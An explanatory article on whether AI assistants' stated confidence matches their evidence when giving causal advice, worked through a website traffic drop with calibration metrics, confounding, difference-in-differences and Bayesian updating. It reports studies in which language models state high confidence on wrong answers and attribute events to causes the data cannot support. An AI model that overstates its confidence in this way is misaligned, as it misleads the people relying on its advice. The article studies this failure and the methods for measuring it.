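# Calibrated uncertainty in AI recommendations when causal evidence is weak

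## What does it mean for an AI's confidence to match its evidence?

People often ask AI assistants why a website lost visitors, why a server failed or why someone slept badly, and what to do about it. Some answers have good evidence behind them and others almost none, but readers can use both kinds if they are told which is which. Weather forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed precise ways to check whether stated confidence is justified. These methods are harder to apply to causal advice because most of them assume that someone eventually learns the right answer.

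Suppose a website gets 10,000 clicks a week from search engines. Its owner rewrites 40 guides, and weekly clicks fall to 8,000. The owner tells an AI assistant this and asks what happened. The assistant replies that the rewrite caused the drop and that the owner should restore the old guides.

### Three claims in one reply

That clicks fell by 2,000 a week is an observation. Short of a fault in the counting software, it is close to certain.

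The claim that the rewrite caused the drop in clicks means that clicks would have stayed higher if the owner had left the guides alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened that week without the rewrite. The two click totals and the date of the rewrite are consistent with the claim, but also with other explanations, such as a change in the search engine's ranking rules that same week.

The recommendation to undo the rewrite depends on more than the causal claim. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rewrite caused the fall, and a 70% chance that, if it did, restoring the old text would bring the clicks back. Then the chance that undoing the rewrite works in this way is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The recommendation also depends on how much time and money the step would take. A weak causal claim may justify a small step that the owner can reverse, but even a fairly strong claim may not justify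 one that takes a lot of time or money.

So the three claims deserve different degrees of confidence, but the assistant's reply states them all in the same tone. This is uniform confidence, meaning the same assurance for well-supported and poorly supported claims.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so the single reply about the website can't show it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each claim and a judgment of whether the claim was correct. The website reply supplies neither. Someone would have to translate its wording into a number; Wang and Zhang (2026),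 in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the example of mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3. Researchers may also never learn whether the reply was right about the cause.

Wang and Zhang ask for discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that a system should give higher confidence to true claims than to false ones. A system can have one of these properties and completely lack the other.

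Three AI systems assess the same 100 causal claims, and later investigation finds that 60 are true. System A assigns 90% confidence to every claim. System B assigns 60% to every claim. System C assigns 90% to 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

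$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here N is the number of claims and n_b is the number in bin b. System A's claims all fall in one bin, with a gap of |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The other two systems have no gap.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

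$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. System A's squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of the 60 true claims and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each of the 40 false ones. These errors add up to 33, and dividing by the 100 claims gives a score of 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.24 for System B and 0.15 for System C.

Researchers measure discrimination alone with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half, so a system with no discrimination gets 0.5. The 60 true and 40 false claims make 2,400 pairs. System C ranks 1,575 of them correctly, ties 750 and reverses 75.

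| System | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 50 claims, 30% on 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the owner no information specific to the website. It would assign 60% to the claim about the rewrite and to every other causal claim, so its confidence is as uniform as System A's. It still improves on System A, because it stops the owner from acting as though nine in ten such claims were true. System C would show the owner whether this claim belongs with those that are right nine times in ten or those that are right three times in ten. *CALIBER* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. A model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question can look well calibrated,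 even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### Why recalibration cannot supply discrimination

Anyone who knows System A's record can correct its calibration by reading every "90%" as 60%, which turns it into System B. Relabelling cannot turn B into System C, because B gives every claim the same confidence. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, the general rule for weather forecasts is that statistical correction can always fix reliability (their word for calibration) but cannot improve resolution, which is how well different forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

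The Brier score includes both a reliability penalty and resolution, which *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives as differences between scores. The reliability penalty is how much a forecaster's score would fall after recalibration. For System A, this is 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a forecast that always gives the overall rate. This is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 for System C and zero for A and B.

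All this is older than computing's interest in it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau because existing scoring schemes tempted forecasters to play the system and forecast something other than what they believed. His score removes the temptation. If a claim has true probability q and the forecaster gives p, the expected score is

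$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Brier also saw the weakness of calibration by itself. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1. (Brier summed over both rain and no rain, so his published values are twice those of the formula used today.)

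Another defect of expected calibration error is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system assigns 80% confidence to 50 claims, of which 25 are true, and 40% to another 50, of which 35 are true. The system is more confident in the group with fewer true claims. If all 100 claims go in one bin, average confidence and the share of true claims are both 60%, so the error is zero. With one bin for each confidence level, the error is 0.30.

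### What language models do

Off-the-shelf models look more like System A than the other two. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers came with high confidence. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised miscalibration. Expected calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. Training had changed how often the model gave each of a few dominant confidence values, so that the average was about right, which is roughly the step from System A to System B. From an easier test set to a harder one, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

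*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a real case close to System B. The study used 842 questions to compare the confidence a model states in words, after recalibration, with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbal confidence had the better expected calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. Only about 28% of the answers were correct, and the recalibrated verbal confidence stayed near that overall rate, never going above 50% in nine of ten combinations of model and task.

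The same study gives a reason to doubt that a model's confidence is a single quantity. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. Ghosh and colleagues also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under this scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions where they had reported at least 90% confidence.

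These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence would earn 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. One of the two models that scored 0.103, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It would have scored about 0.143 if it had reported 82.7% confidence in every answer, so its confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. It is unclear how far this carries over to causal questions. The benchmark deliberately mixes calculations with questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and telling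 those two kinds apart is easier than telling a well-supported cause from a merely plausible one.

### A probability and the evidence behind it

Even a system with good discrimination doesn't show how much evidence it has if it reports only a probability. Suppose two advisers both put the chance that the rewrite caused the fall at 50%. One has spent a week studying page-by-page records and search rankings, and has found evidence for and against. The other has seen only two weekly totals. The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether the claim proves true or false.

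The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) separates the balance of evidence (which way it leans and how far) from its weight (how much of it there is). Evidence can be balanced because it conflicts, as it does for the adviser with the records, or because there is too little of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount "weight of argument", and Peden (2018) keeps that phrase because "weight of evidence" has other uses, including the balance itself. The strength of evidence for a causal claim includes both balance and weight, that is, how much the evidence favours the claim over its rivals and how good that evidence is.

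New evidence moves a probability more when there was little evidence behind it to begin with. If a coin has never been tossed and we treat every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads is 50%. Ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12, or about 92%. A coin that has already landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses also has a 50% probability of heads, but the same ten heads raise it only to 50.5%. The adviser with two weekly totals is in a position like that of the untossed coin. Learning that the pages nobody touched lost just as many clicks could move that 50% a long way.

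Philosophers disagree about whether a single number can ever express confidence that matches the evidence. Those who favour imprecise probabilities would use a range instead. Their standard example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, and the chance of drawing blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities makes both preferences rational for someone who maximises expected gain. Defenders of precise probabilities can reply that people suspect a trick when somebody else has set up the bet. The dispute has limited importance for the website. If the owner had to act immediately, with no chance to learn more, it would be defensible to treat the two 50%s alike.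 Usually the owner can wait a day and gather more evidence, and even a defender of precise probabilities then has more reason to do so when the 50% rests on two totals.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, which more data can supply, and aleatoric when it comes from chance variation, which more data will not reduce. Weekly clicks, for example, vary by chance. A longer history would show the owner how much they usually vary, but next week's count would still vary by about that much. Aleatoric uncertainty is the q(1 − q) term in Brier's expected score, the part that remains when the forecaster has the probability exactly right.

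In *Uncertainty in Causality*, Cui, Mouchel and Faltings (2025) add a third category to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for causal questions. They call it ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the causal link exists. They illustrate all three with a trial of a new blood-pressure drug. Patients react differently to the drug even under controlled conditions (aleatoric), nobody has recorded their diet and exercise (epistemic), and the drop in blood pressure may only have coincided with taking the drug (ontological). The categories overlap, as they acknowledge, since missing information about diet could be what leaves the causal link in doubt.

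*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* draws a practical rule from the two-way version: abstain when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieve more information or train further when it is epistemic. The first half seems too strict for advice, since an assistant that cannot predict next week's clicks exactly can still give a useful range. The second half works only if the new information is of the right kind. Whether the rewrite reduced the site's clicks is a question about the past with a definite answer, so the uncertainty is epistemic. But another year of weekly totals would show the owner how much the count normally varies, and little about whether the rewrite or something else that happened in the same week caused the loss of 2,000 clicks.

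## Why does a fall in traffic after a content change not show that the change caused it?

How much of the fall the rewrite caused depends on how many clicks the website would have had that week without it. That number is a counterfactual, meaning a value that would have occurred if something had gone differently. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, define the effect of an intervention as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For the website, that is

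$$\text{effect of the rewrite} = 8{,}000 - \text{clicks without the rewrite}$$

If clicks would have stayed at 10,000 without the rewrite, the rewrite reduced them by 2,000. If they would have fallen to 8,000 anyway, it had no effect, and if they would have fallen to 7,500, it added 500. The owner's two totals are consistent with all three cases. An assistant that blames the rewrite for the whole fall assumes that clicks would otherwise have stayed at 10,000, which is only right if nothing else that affects search traffic changed between the two counts.

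### What else lowers search traffic

Google's guide to drops in search traffic covers technical faults, security problems, spam penalties, ranking updates, seasonal or changing demand, moved pages and errors in Google's own reports. Site owners can look for signs of most of these in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for websites, which shows clicks, impressions (how often a link to the site appeared on a results page) and the site's average position in the results. Google Trends, a public tool, tracks how often people search for a topic.

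| Possible cause | What the owner would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Technical fault | More crawling or indexing errors. A server failure hits the whole site at once, while a tag that wrongly excludes a page from search acts more slowly, as Google revisits the page. |
| Security problem | An entry in the Security Issues report |
| Spam penalty | Lower positions or missing pages, with an entry in the Manual Actions report if a human reviewer took the decision |
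| Ranking update | Lower positions for many searches, starting near the date of an update |
| Seasonal or changing demand | Fewer impressions and clicks at steady positions, and fewer searches in Google Trends. A seasonal dip also appears in last year's figures. |
| Reporting error | A notice on Google's page of data anomalies, and no matching fall in the site's own visitor logs |
| AI summary above the results | Fewer clicks for the same impressions and positions |
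| The rewrite | Losses concentrated in the 40 guides, with lower positions or fewer clicks per impression |

Different causes can leave the same traces. Lower positions could come from a ranking update or from a rewrite that made the guides worse. Steady impressions with fewer clicks could come from an AI summary, but Google's guide also lists unappealing page titles as a possible reason, and the owner may have changed the titles during the rewrite.

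The rewrite could also have caused the fall through something other than the new text. If the owner moved the guides to new addresses during the rewrite, Google would need time to process the move, and rankings could fluctuate for weeks. The rewrite would then have caused the drop, but restoring the old text would not reverse it.

Google updates its ranking systems often enough that an update could easily fall in the same week as a content change. For 2026, Google's status dashboard lists core updates, which are broad changes to the ranking systems, starting on 27 March and 21 May and each lasting about 12 days. It also lists spam updates starting on 24 June and 18 August. Search Engine Journal counted the March core update as the third confirmed update in roughly five weeks. Google also makes smaller changes, so an update may have happened even if the dashboard shows none.

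The timing of the fall is also weak evidence that the rewrite caused it. According to Google's guide, some changes to a site take effect within days and others take several months, so an immediate fall might have come too soon to be the result of the new text.

Google's guide leaves out AI summaries, although there is now experimental evidence that they reduce clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one of three randomly assigned groups, the extension hid AI Overviews, Google's generated answers. For another, it left the results unchanged. Overviews came up on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 unpaid links when they could see the overview and 0.61 when it was hidden, so the overviews cut these clicks by about 38%. Agarwal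 and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, these two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the drop.

AI overviews explain the website's sudden fall in traffic only if they began to appear for its topics, or moved up the page, around the time of the rewrite. The owner can check part of this. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a separate count of a site's impressions in AI features. But in August 2026 the report still had no data on clicks or search terms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026). The owner could therefore see that the site had appeared in AI features, but not how many visits those features had replaced.

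### A loss that existed only in the reports

An earlier version of Google's guide (2021) listed five main causes of a fall in traffic, and reporting errors were not among them. Since then, site owners have had good reason to check for reporting errors too.

Until September 2025, anyone could add "&num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results on one page instead of ten. Companies that track rankings used this to collect results automatically. When their software loaded such a page, all 100 links could gain an impression, including links that few people would have scrolled to. Google disabled the parameter around 12–14 September, and impressions fell sharply on many sites. In *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*, Goodwin reported an analysis of 319 sites by search consultant Tyler Gargula. Impressions fell on 87.7% of the sites, and 77.6% appeared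 for fewer search terms. The headline called this lost visibility, but Goodwin warned in the article that some of the earlier data might not have been real.

*Google Removes &num=100 Parameter* (Gargula, 2025) gives an example of how a page's impressions could fall even though just as many people see its link. The page gets 100 impressions from people, at position 8, and 500 from automated tools, at position 67. Without the tools, its impressions fall from 600 to 100 and its average position improves from 57.2 to 8. An owner who had rewritten the page that week and looked only at impressions would have seen an 83% fall that the rewrite did not cause.

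Google has not confirmed that automated tools explain the drop. It told Search Engine Roundtable only that it does not formally support the parameter (*Google Kinda Comments On Search Console Impressions Dip*). Blaming the tools is therefore also a causal inference, but it rests on more than timing. In Gargula's data, the sites lost listings on the third page of results and beyond, where automated tools would have produced most of the impressions and people very few.

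Before the change, the inflated counts may also have led people to blame the wrong cause. In 2025 many sites had rising impressions and falling clicks, a pattern that PPC Land linked to the spread of AI Overviews. In Browser Media's *Ranking Drop SEO*, a practitioner admits having assumed that the overviews were entirely responsible for a drop in clicks per impression. The end of "num=100" made the writer doubt the impression counts. If automated tools add impressions, clicks per impression fall even when people click as often as before.

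In *Data anomalies in Search Console*, Google confirms a different error, which distorted impression counts from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026. A Google spokesperson quoted by PPC Land (2026) said that the error had inflated the counts, and Search Engine Land reports that Google will not correct the past figures. Google advises site owners to look at 16 months of data to spot seasonal dips, and in autumn 2026 that period still includes many months of faulty impression counts.

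The website's owner lost clicks, though, and Google says this fault did not affect clicks. Google's page lists errors that lowered reported clicks in 2026, but they affected job listings and Discover, its feed of suggested articles. A reporting error could still explain a lasting fall in ordinary search clicks, but it seems less likely than a ranking update or a change in demand.

### Coincidences and confounders

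A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can move together without one causing the other. Suppose the owner chose to rewrite these 40 guides because interest in their topics had been fading for months. That fading interest would also have lowered the guides' clicks afterwards, even without the rewrite. A ranking update that happened to start in the week of the rewrite could also explain the fall, but it isn't a confounder because it didn't influence the owner's decision to rewrite.

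Looking at more cases helps rule out coincidences but not confounders. An owner who reviewed ten past rewrites would be unlikely to find that a ranking update coincided with every one. But if the owner had rewritten each page because its clicks were already declining, clicks would have fallen after most of the rewrites, which would look like strong evidence that rewrites do harm.

Confounding also affects simple statistics about AI summaries. According to Pew Research Center figures reported by Fortune (2025), 8% of Google users clicked an ordinary search result when they saw a summary, and users who saw no summary did so about twice as often. The type of question is a likely confounder. A simple factual question may be more likely to trigger a summary, and the person asking it may also have less need to visit a website. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by comparing searches that would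 have triggered a summary in both groups. They found a 38% reduction in clicks, somewhat smaller than the roughly 50% difference in Pew's figures, although the two studies measured clicks differently.

### Comparing rewritten and untouched pages

The owner can estimate the counterfactual from the pages that nobody rewrote. Suppose the two weekly totals are a month apart. In that time the 40 guides fell from 6,000 clicks a week to 4,500, or 25%, and the site's other pages fell from 4,000 to 3,500, or 12.5%. If the guides would also have lost 12.5% without the rewrite, their expected total is

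$$6{,}000 \times \frac{3{,}500}{4{,}000} = 5{,}250$$

The guides got 4,500 clicks, 750 fewer than expected. On this estimate, the site would have lost the other 1,250 of its 2,000 lost clicks even without the change, 750 from the guides and 500 from the untouched pages.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without the rewrite, traffic to both groups of pages would have changed by the same proportion. The owner can't test this directly, because there is no record of what traffic would have been without the rewrite, but can check whether traffic to the two groups changed by similar proportions in earlier months.

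The assumption fails if the owner chose the guides because they were declining. Suppose they had already been losing a further 5% a month compared with the other pages. Their expected total would then be 5,250 × 0.95, or about 4,988, and the shortfall only about 488. If the further decline had been 14.3% a month, there would be no shortfall to attribute to the rewrite. If the owner instead picked the guides after one unusually bad week, their traffic would probably have recovered somewhat without the rewrite, so the comparison would understate any harm the rewrite did.

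The estimate also depends on whether the owner compares percentages or absolute numbers. If the owner assumes that the guides would have lost 500 clicks, as the untouched pages did, instead of 12.5%, the expected total is 5,500 and the shortfall is 1,000. Percentages make more sense here because a general fall in searches would take more clicks from the larger group.

The comparison also assumes that the rewrite did not affect traffic to the other pages. If the new guides lowered Google's assessment of the whole site, the untouched pages fell partly because of the rewrite, and the estimate of 750 is too low. If some searchers clicked on an untouched page of the site instead of a rewritten guide, the estimate is too high.

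Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the same method on about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. Google made AI Overviews a default feature in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany during the study period, which ended that December. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles, from 4,222 to 3,559, and by 10.8% for the German ones, from 624 to 557. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%, and the ratio of the two gives a relative fall of 5.45%. Anyone who looked only at the English totals would have attributed a loss almost three times as large to the overviews. A similar comparison with French articles gave 4.82%.

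Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the parallel-trends assumption in several ways. English and German traffic showed no significant drift apart in the five months before May 2024, and when they pretended that the overviews had arrived in March, they found no significant effect. The German comparison still showed a decline if the trends diverged after May by up to 40% of the largest change seen before it, which is not a very wide margin. The choice of comparison group also made a large difference. Comparing with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.53%. They treat this figure as support only for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition's audience differs too much from the others.

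About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some searches. The 5.45% is therefore an average that includes many visits the overviews could not have affected. This is one reason it is so much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 38%, which applies only to searches that triggered an overview.

### Updating the probability of each cause

The comparison estimates how many clicks the rewrite cost. The owner might also ask how probable each explanation is, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. We start with a probability for each cause (the prior) and multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that cause were the true one. We then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

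$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{cause})}{\text{sum of the same product over all causes}}$$

The calculation below assumes, for simplicity, that exactly one of four causes lowered the clicks. Its priors and likelihoods are invented, and it doesn't use the page comparison. The first piece of evidence is that clicks fell soon after the rewrite. The second is that the guides kept their positions in the search results while Google Trends showed fewer searches for their topics.

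| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the timing | After the timing | Likelihood of steady positions and fewer searches | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 25% | 0.8 | 43% | 0.1 | 16% |
| Ranking update | 30% | 0.4 | 26% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Demand | 30% | 0.4 | 26% | 0.7 | 67% |
| Measurement | 15% | 0.2 | 6% | 0.3 | 7% |

For the rewrite, the product is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The four products add up to 0.47, so the probability that the rewrite caused the fall is 0.20 divided by 0.47, or 43%. The timing makes the rewrite the most probable single cause, but there is still a 57% chance that something else was responsible. An assistant that named the rewrite without qualification would be giving an answer that is more likely wrong than right without saying so.

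The second piece of evidence, a drop in searches, makes lower demand the most probable cause, at 67%. A rewrite can't reduce how often people search for a topic, so if the rewrite caused the fall in traffic, the drop in searches would be a coincidence. That drop has a likelihood of 0.1 whether the cause was the rewrite or a ranking update, so the rewrite remains five thirds as probable as the update.

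The answer depends on the starting probabilities. Starting with 50% on the rewrite, and reducing the other three causes in proportion, would give 36% on the rewrite and 51% on demand. The likelihoods are also open to dispute. The 0.8 for timing assumes that a harmful rewrite would usually show its effects quickly, which Google's guide gives some reason to doubt. Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known.

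A bigger simplification is the assumption that exactly one of the four causes produced the fall. The list omits a technical fault and an AI summary, so the 67% for demand is too high if either is a serious possibility. Causes can also act together. Demand could have fallen across the whole site while duller titles further reduced clicks to the guides. That would fit the page comparison, in which the untouched pages lost 12.5% and the guides lost more. The analysis would then need to estimate how much of the fall each cause produced.

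### How much each kind of comparison can support

A before-and-after comparison is the weakest design. The totals of 10,000 and 8,000 support the claim that clicks fell, but leave every explanation open.

An interrupted time series uses many weekly counts from before and after the rewrite. The owner projects the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward and compares the projection with the actual counts. This would reveal whether the guides had already been losing 5% a month, or whether clicks drop every year at this time. It can provide evidence that something changed around the date of the rewrite, but a ranking update in the same week would produce the same change.

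A comparison group deals with that problem if the update affects both groups of pages equally. If the update reduced traffic to guides more than to other pages, the difference would still look like an effect of the rewrite. Agarwal and Sen make this objection to the Wikipedia study, arguing that something else could have affected English and German traffic differently in the same months.

Bayesian structural time series combine the two designs. Brodersen and colleagues at Google developed the method and released software for it. The model uses data from before the intervention to estimate how closely other series, such as traffic to untouched pages or searches for related topics, tracked the series of interest. It gives more weight to those that predicted it well. It then uses their later values to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, with a range that widens as the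 forecast moves further from the intervention. Standard difference-in-differences often compares only two points in time, and its ranges can be too narrow because it doesn't account for how each week's traffic resembles the last.

Brodersen and colleagues checked the method against a randomised experiment in which an advertiser ran a six-week campaign in 95 of 190 US regions, chosen at random within pairs with similar sales. The experiment's own analysis estimated that the campaign increased visits to the advertiser's site by 84,700 clicks, with a range of 19% to 22%. The method estimated an increase of 22% (range 13% to 30%) when it used the regions without adverts as controls, and 21% (12% to 30%) when it used only Google Trends data on searches related to the advertiser's industry. When applied to the regions without adverts, where it should have found no effect, it estimated an increase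 of 2% (−6% to 10%).

Their conclusion that the method had effectively made the experiment unnecessary goes too far for a case like the website's. The test covered a single campaign, in which regions were randomly chosen to see the adverts. The website's owner chose which guides to rewrite, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when someone picks pages because they are declining. The method also assumes that the intervention doesn't affect the control series and that their relationship to the main series stays the same. In simulations with six months of data after the intervention, the method missed about 90% of effects of 1% and detected most effects of 25%. The website's estimated effect is about 14% (750 out of 5,250 clicks), so the owner might or might not be able to detect it.

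A randomised page test gives the strongest support for a causal claim. If the owner had started with 80 guides and randomly chosen 40 to rewrite, fading interest could not have influenced the choice. Ranking updates and seasonal changes would have affected both groups alike, apart from chance differences.

Those chance differences can be large, because a few pages often get most of the traffic. In the Wikipedia study, the average English article had 4,222 search visits a month before the overviews arrived, but the median article had 628. If two or three popular guides land in the same group, they can largely determine the result. The owner can reduce this risk as the advertiser did, by pairing guides with similar traffic and tossing a coin within each pair. But randomisation doesn't stop pages on one site from competing for the same searches, and a test that lasts a few weeks may miss effects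 that take months to appear. With all 40 guides already rewritten, the owner could still restore 20 chosen at random, but this would test the effect of restoring them and wouldn't directly show the effect of the rewrite.

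## How often do AI systems name causes that their evidence does not support?

An assistant that blames the rewrite for the whole loss of 2,000 clicks claims more than the owner's two totals can support, even if the rewrite later proves to be the cause. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it epistemic overreach when an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if nothing in it is known to be false. Researchers can measure overreach without knowing the true cause by comparing the explanation with the evidence the model had. But a model that never overreaches may still be bad at finding causes. To test how well it finds them, researchers need cases with a known cause, such as software faults introduced on purpose.

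### Explaining a student's unusual day

Zhu and colleagues used three datasets (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience) that combine US college students' mood reports with records of their daily lives from phones and other sensors. They picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student, and asked three language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) what may have contributed. Each model explained each day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of evidence and two sets of instructions, which gave 14,922 explanations.

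The smallest set of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The next added signals such as phone use, calls and conversations. The largest also added context, either the student's classes and deadlines (StudentLife) or location and the university's calendar (the other two datasets).

A day counted as unusual if the measurement was at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. If daily values followed a bell curve, about one day in six would qualify, so many of these low measurements may have had no particular cause. The model was nevertheless told that the day was a substantial deviation and asked to explain it. An assistant is in the same position when a website owner asks why clicks fell and the fall is within the site's normal variation.

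Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no items in five groups. The table also shows how a strict judge would probably mark the reply attributing the drop in clicks to the rewrite.

| Kind of overreach | Items | Marks for the website reply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | A cause the evidence does not support; an association treated as a cause; a mechanism that nobody observed | The first two |
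| Missing context | No mention of relevant gaps; missing data treated as a sign that all was normal; invented context | The first |
| Confidence | Speculation presented as likely or established; too little hedging; a broad conclusion from a short period | The first two |
| Timing | Events in the wrong order; evidence placed on the wrong day; a later event blamed for an earlier one; any other cause and effect that do not fit the timeline | None |
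| Diagnosis | An unsupported health condition; an unsupported state of mind; a minor anomaly presented as a serious problem | None |

The overreach score is the share of items the judge marks. The website reply would get 5 out of 16, or 0.31.

With the less restrictive instructions, which the researchers call the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience. These scores mean that the judge marked between two and three items per explanation on average, and they should not be read as the share of explanations that overreached.

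Unsupported causes were the largest problem. On average, the judge marked 39.4% of an explanation's three causal items for StudentLife, 29.5% for GLOBEM and 32.5% for CollegeExperience. The share of explanations that overreached about causes at least once must be at least as high in each dataset, because an explanation can have at most all three items marked. The true figures could be much higher, since many explanations may have had only one item marked.

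Confidence errors were the next most common, with shares from 0.232 to 0.263, followed by diagnosis errors, from 0.167 to 0.220. Models rarely mishandled missing data (0.017 to 0.035) and almost never got the timing wrong. A typical explanation described the unusual day correctly but then attributed it to a cause the data could not establish, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

One record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day and flagged this as unusually poor sleep. A day has only 24 hours, so the measurement or its processing was probably faulty. GPT-5-nano described the value as abnormal for that student and offered possible explanations for the bad night. The judge marked the unsupported causes, but the rubric has no item for failing to question the data. A website owner whose clicks fell because of a reporting error could get the same kind of answer.

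### When more evidence helps

On average, models speculated less when they had more evidence, though the size of the drop varied by dataset. Between the least evidence and the most, the average open-prompt score fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but hardly changed in StudentLife (0.170 to 0.168). Scores also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Dataset | Open prompt, least evidence | Open prompt, most evidence | Open prompt, all evidence levels | Bounded prompt, all evidence levels |
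|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | StudentLife | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.066 |
| | GLOBEM | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| | CollegeExperience | 0.131 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | StudentLife | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.148 |
| | GLOBEM | 0.177 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.127 |
| | CollegeExperience | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | StudentLife | 0.211 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.080 |
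| | GLOBEM | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.080 |
| | CollegeExperience | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.082 |

Most of the improvement in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience came from Llama, whose score fell to 0.016, or about one marked item in every four explanations. In all three datasets, GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the most evidence than with the least. Llama's low score is hard to interpret because an answer that only repeats the data scores zero. Its explanations may have become more careful, or it may have stopped explaining.

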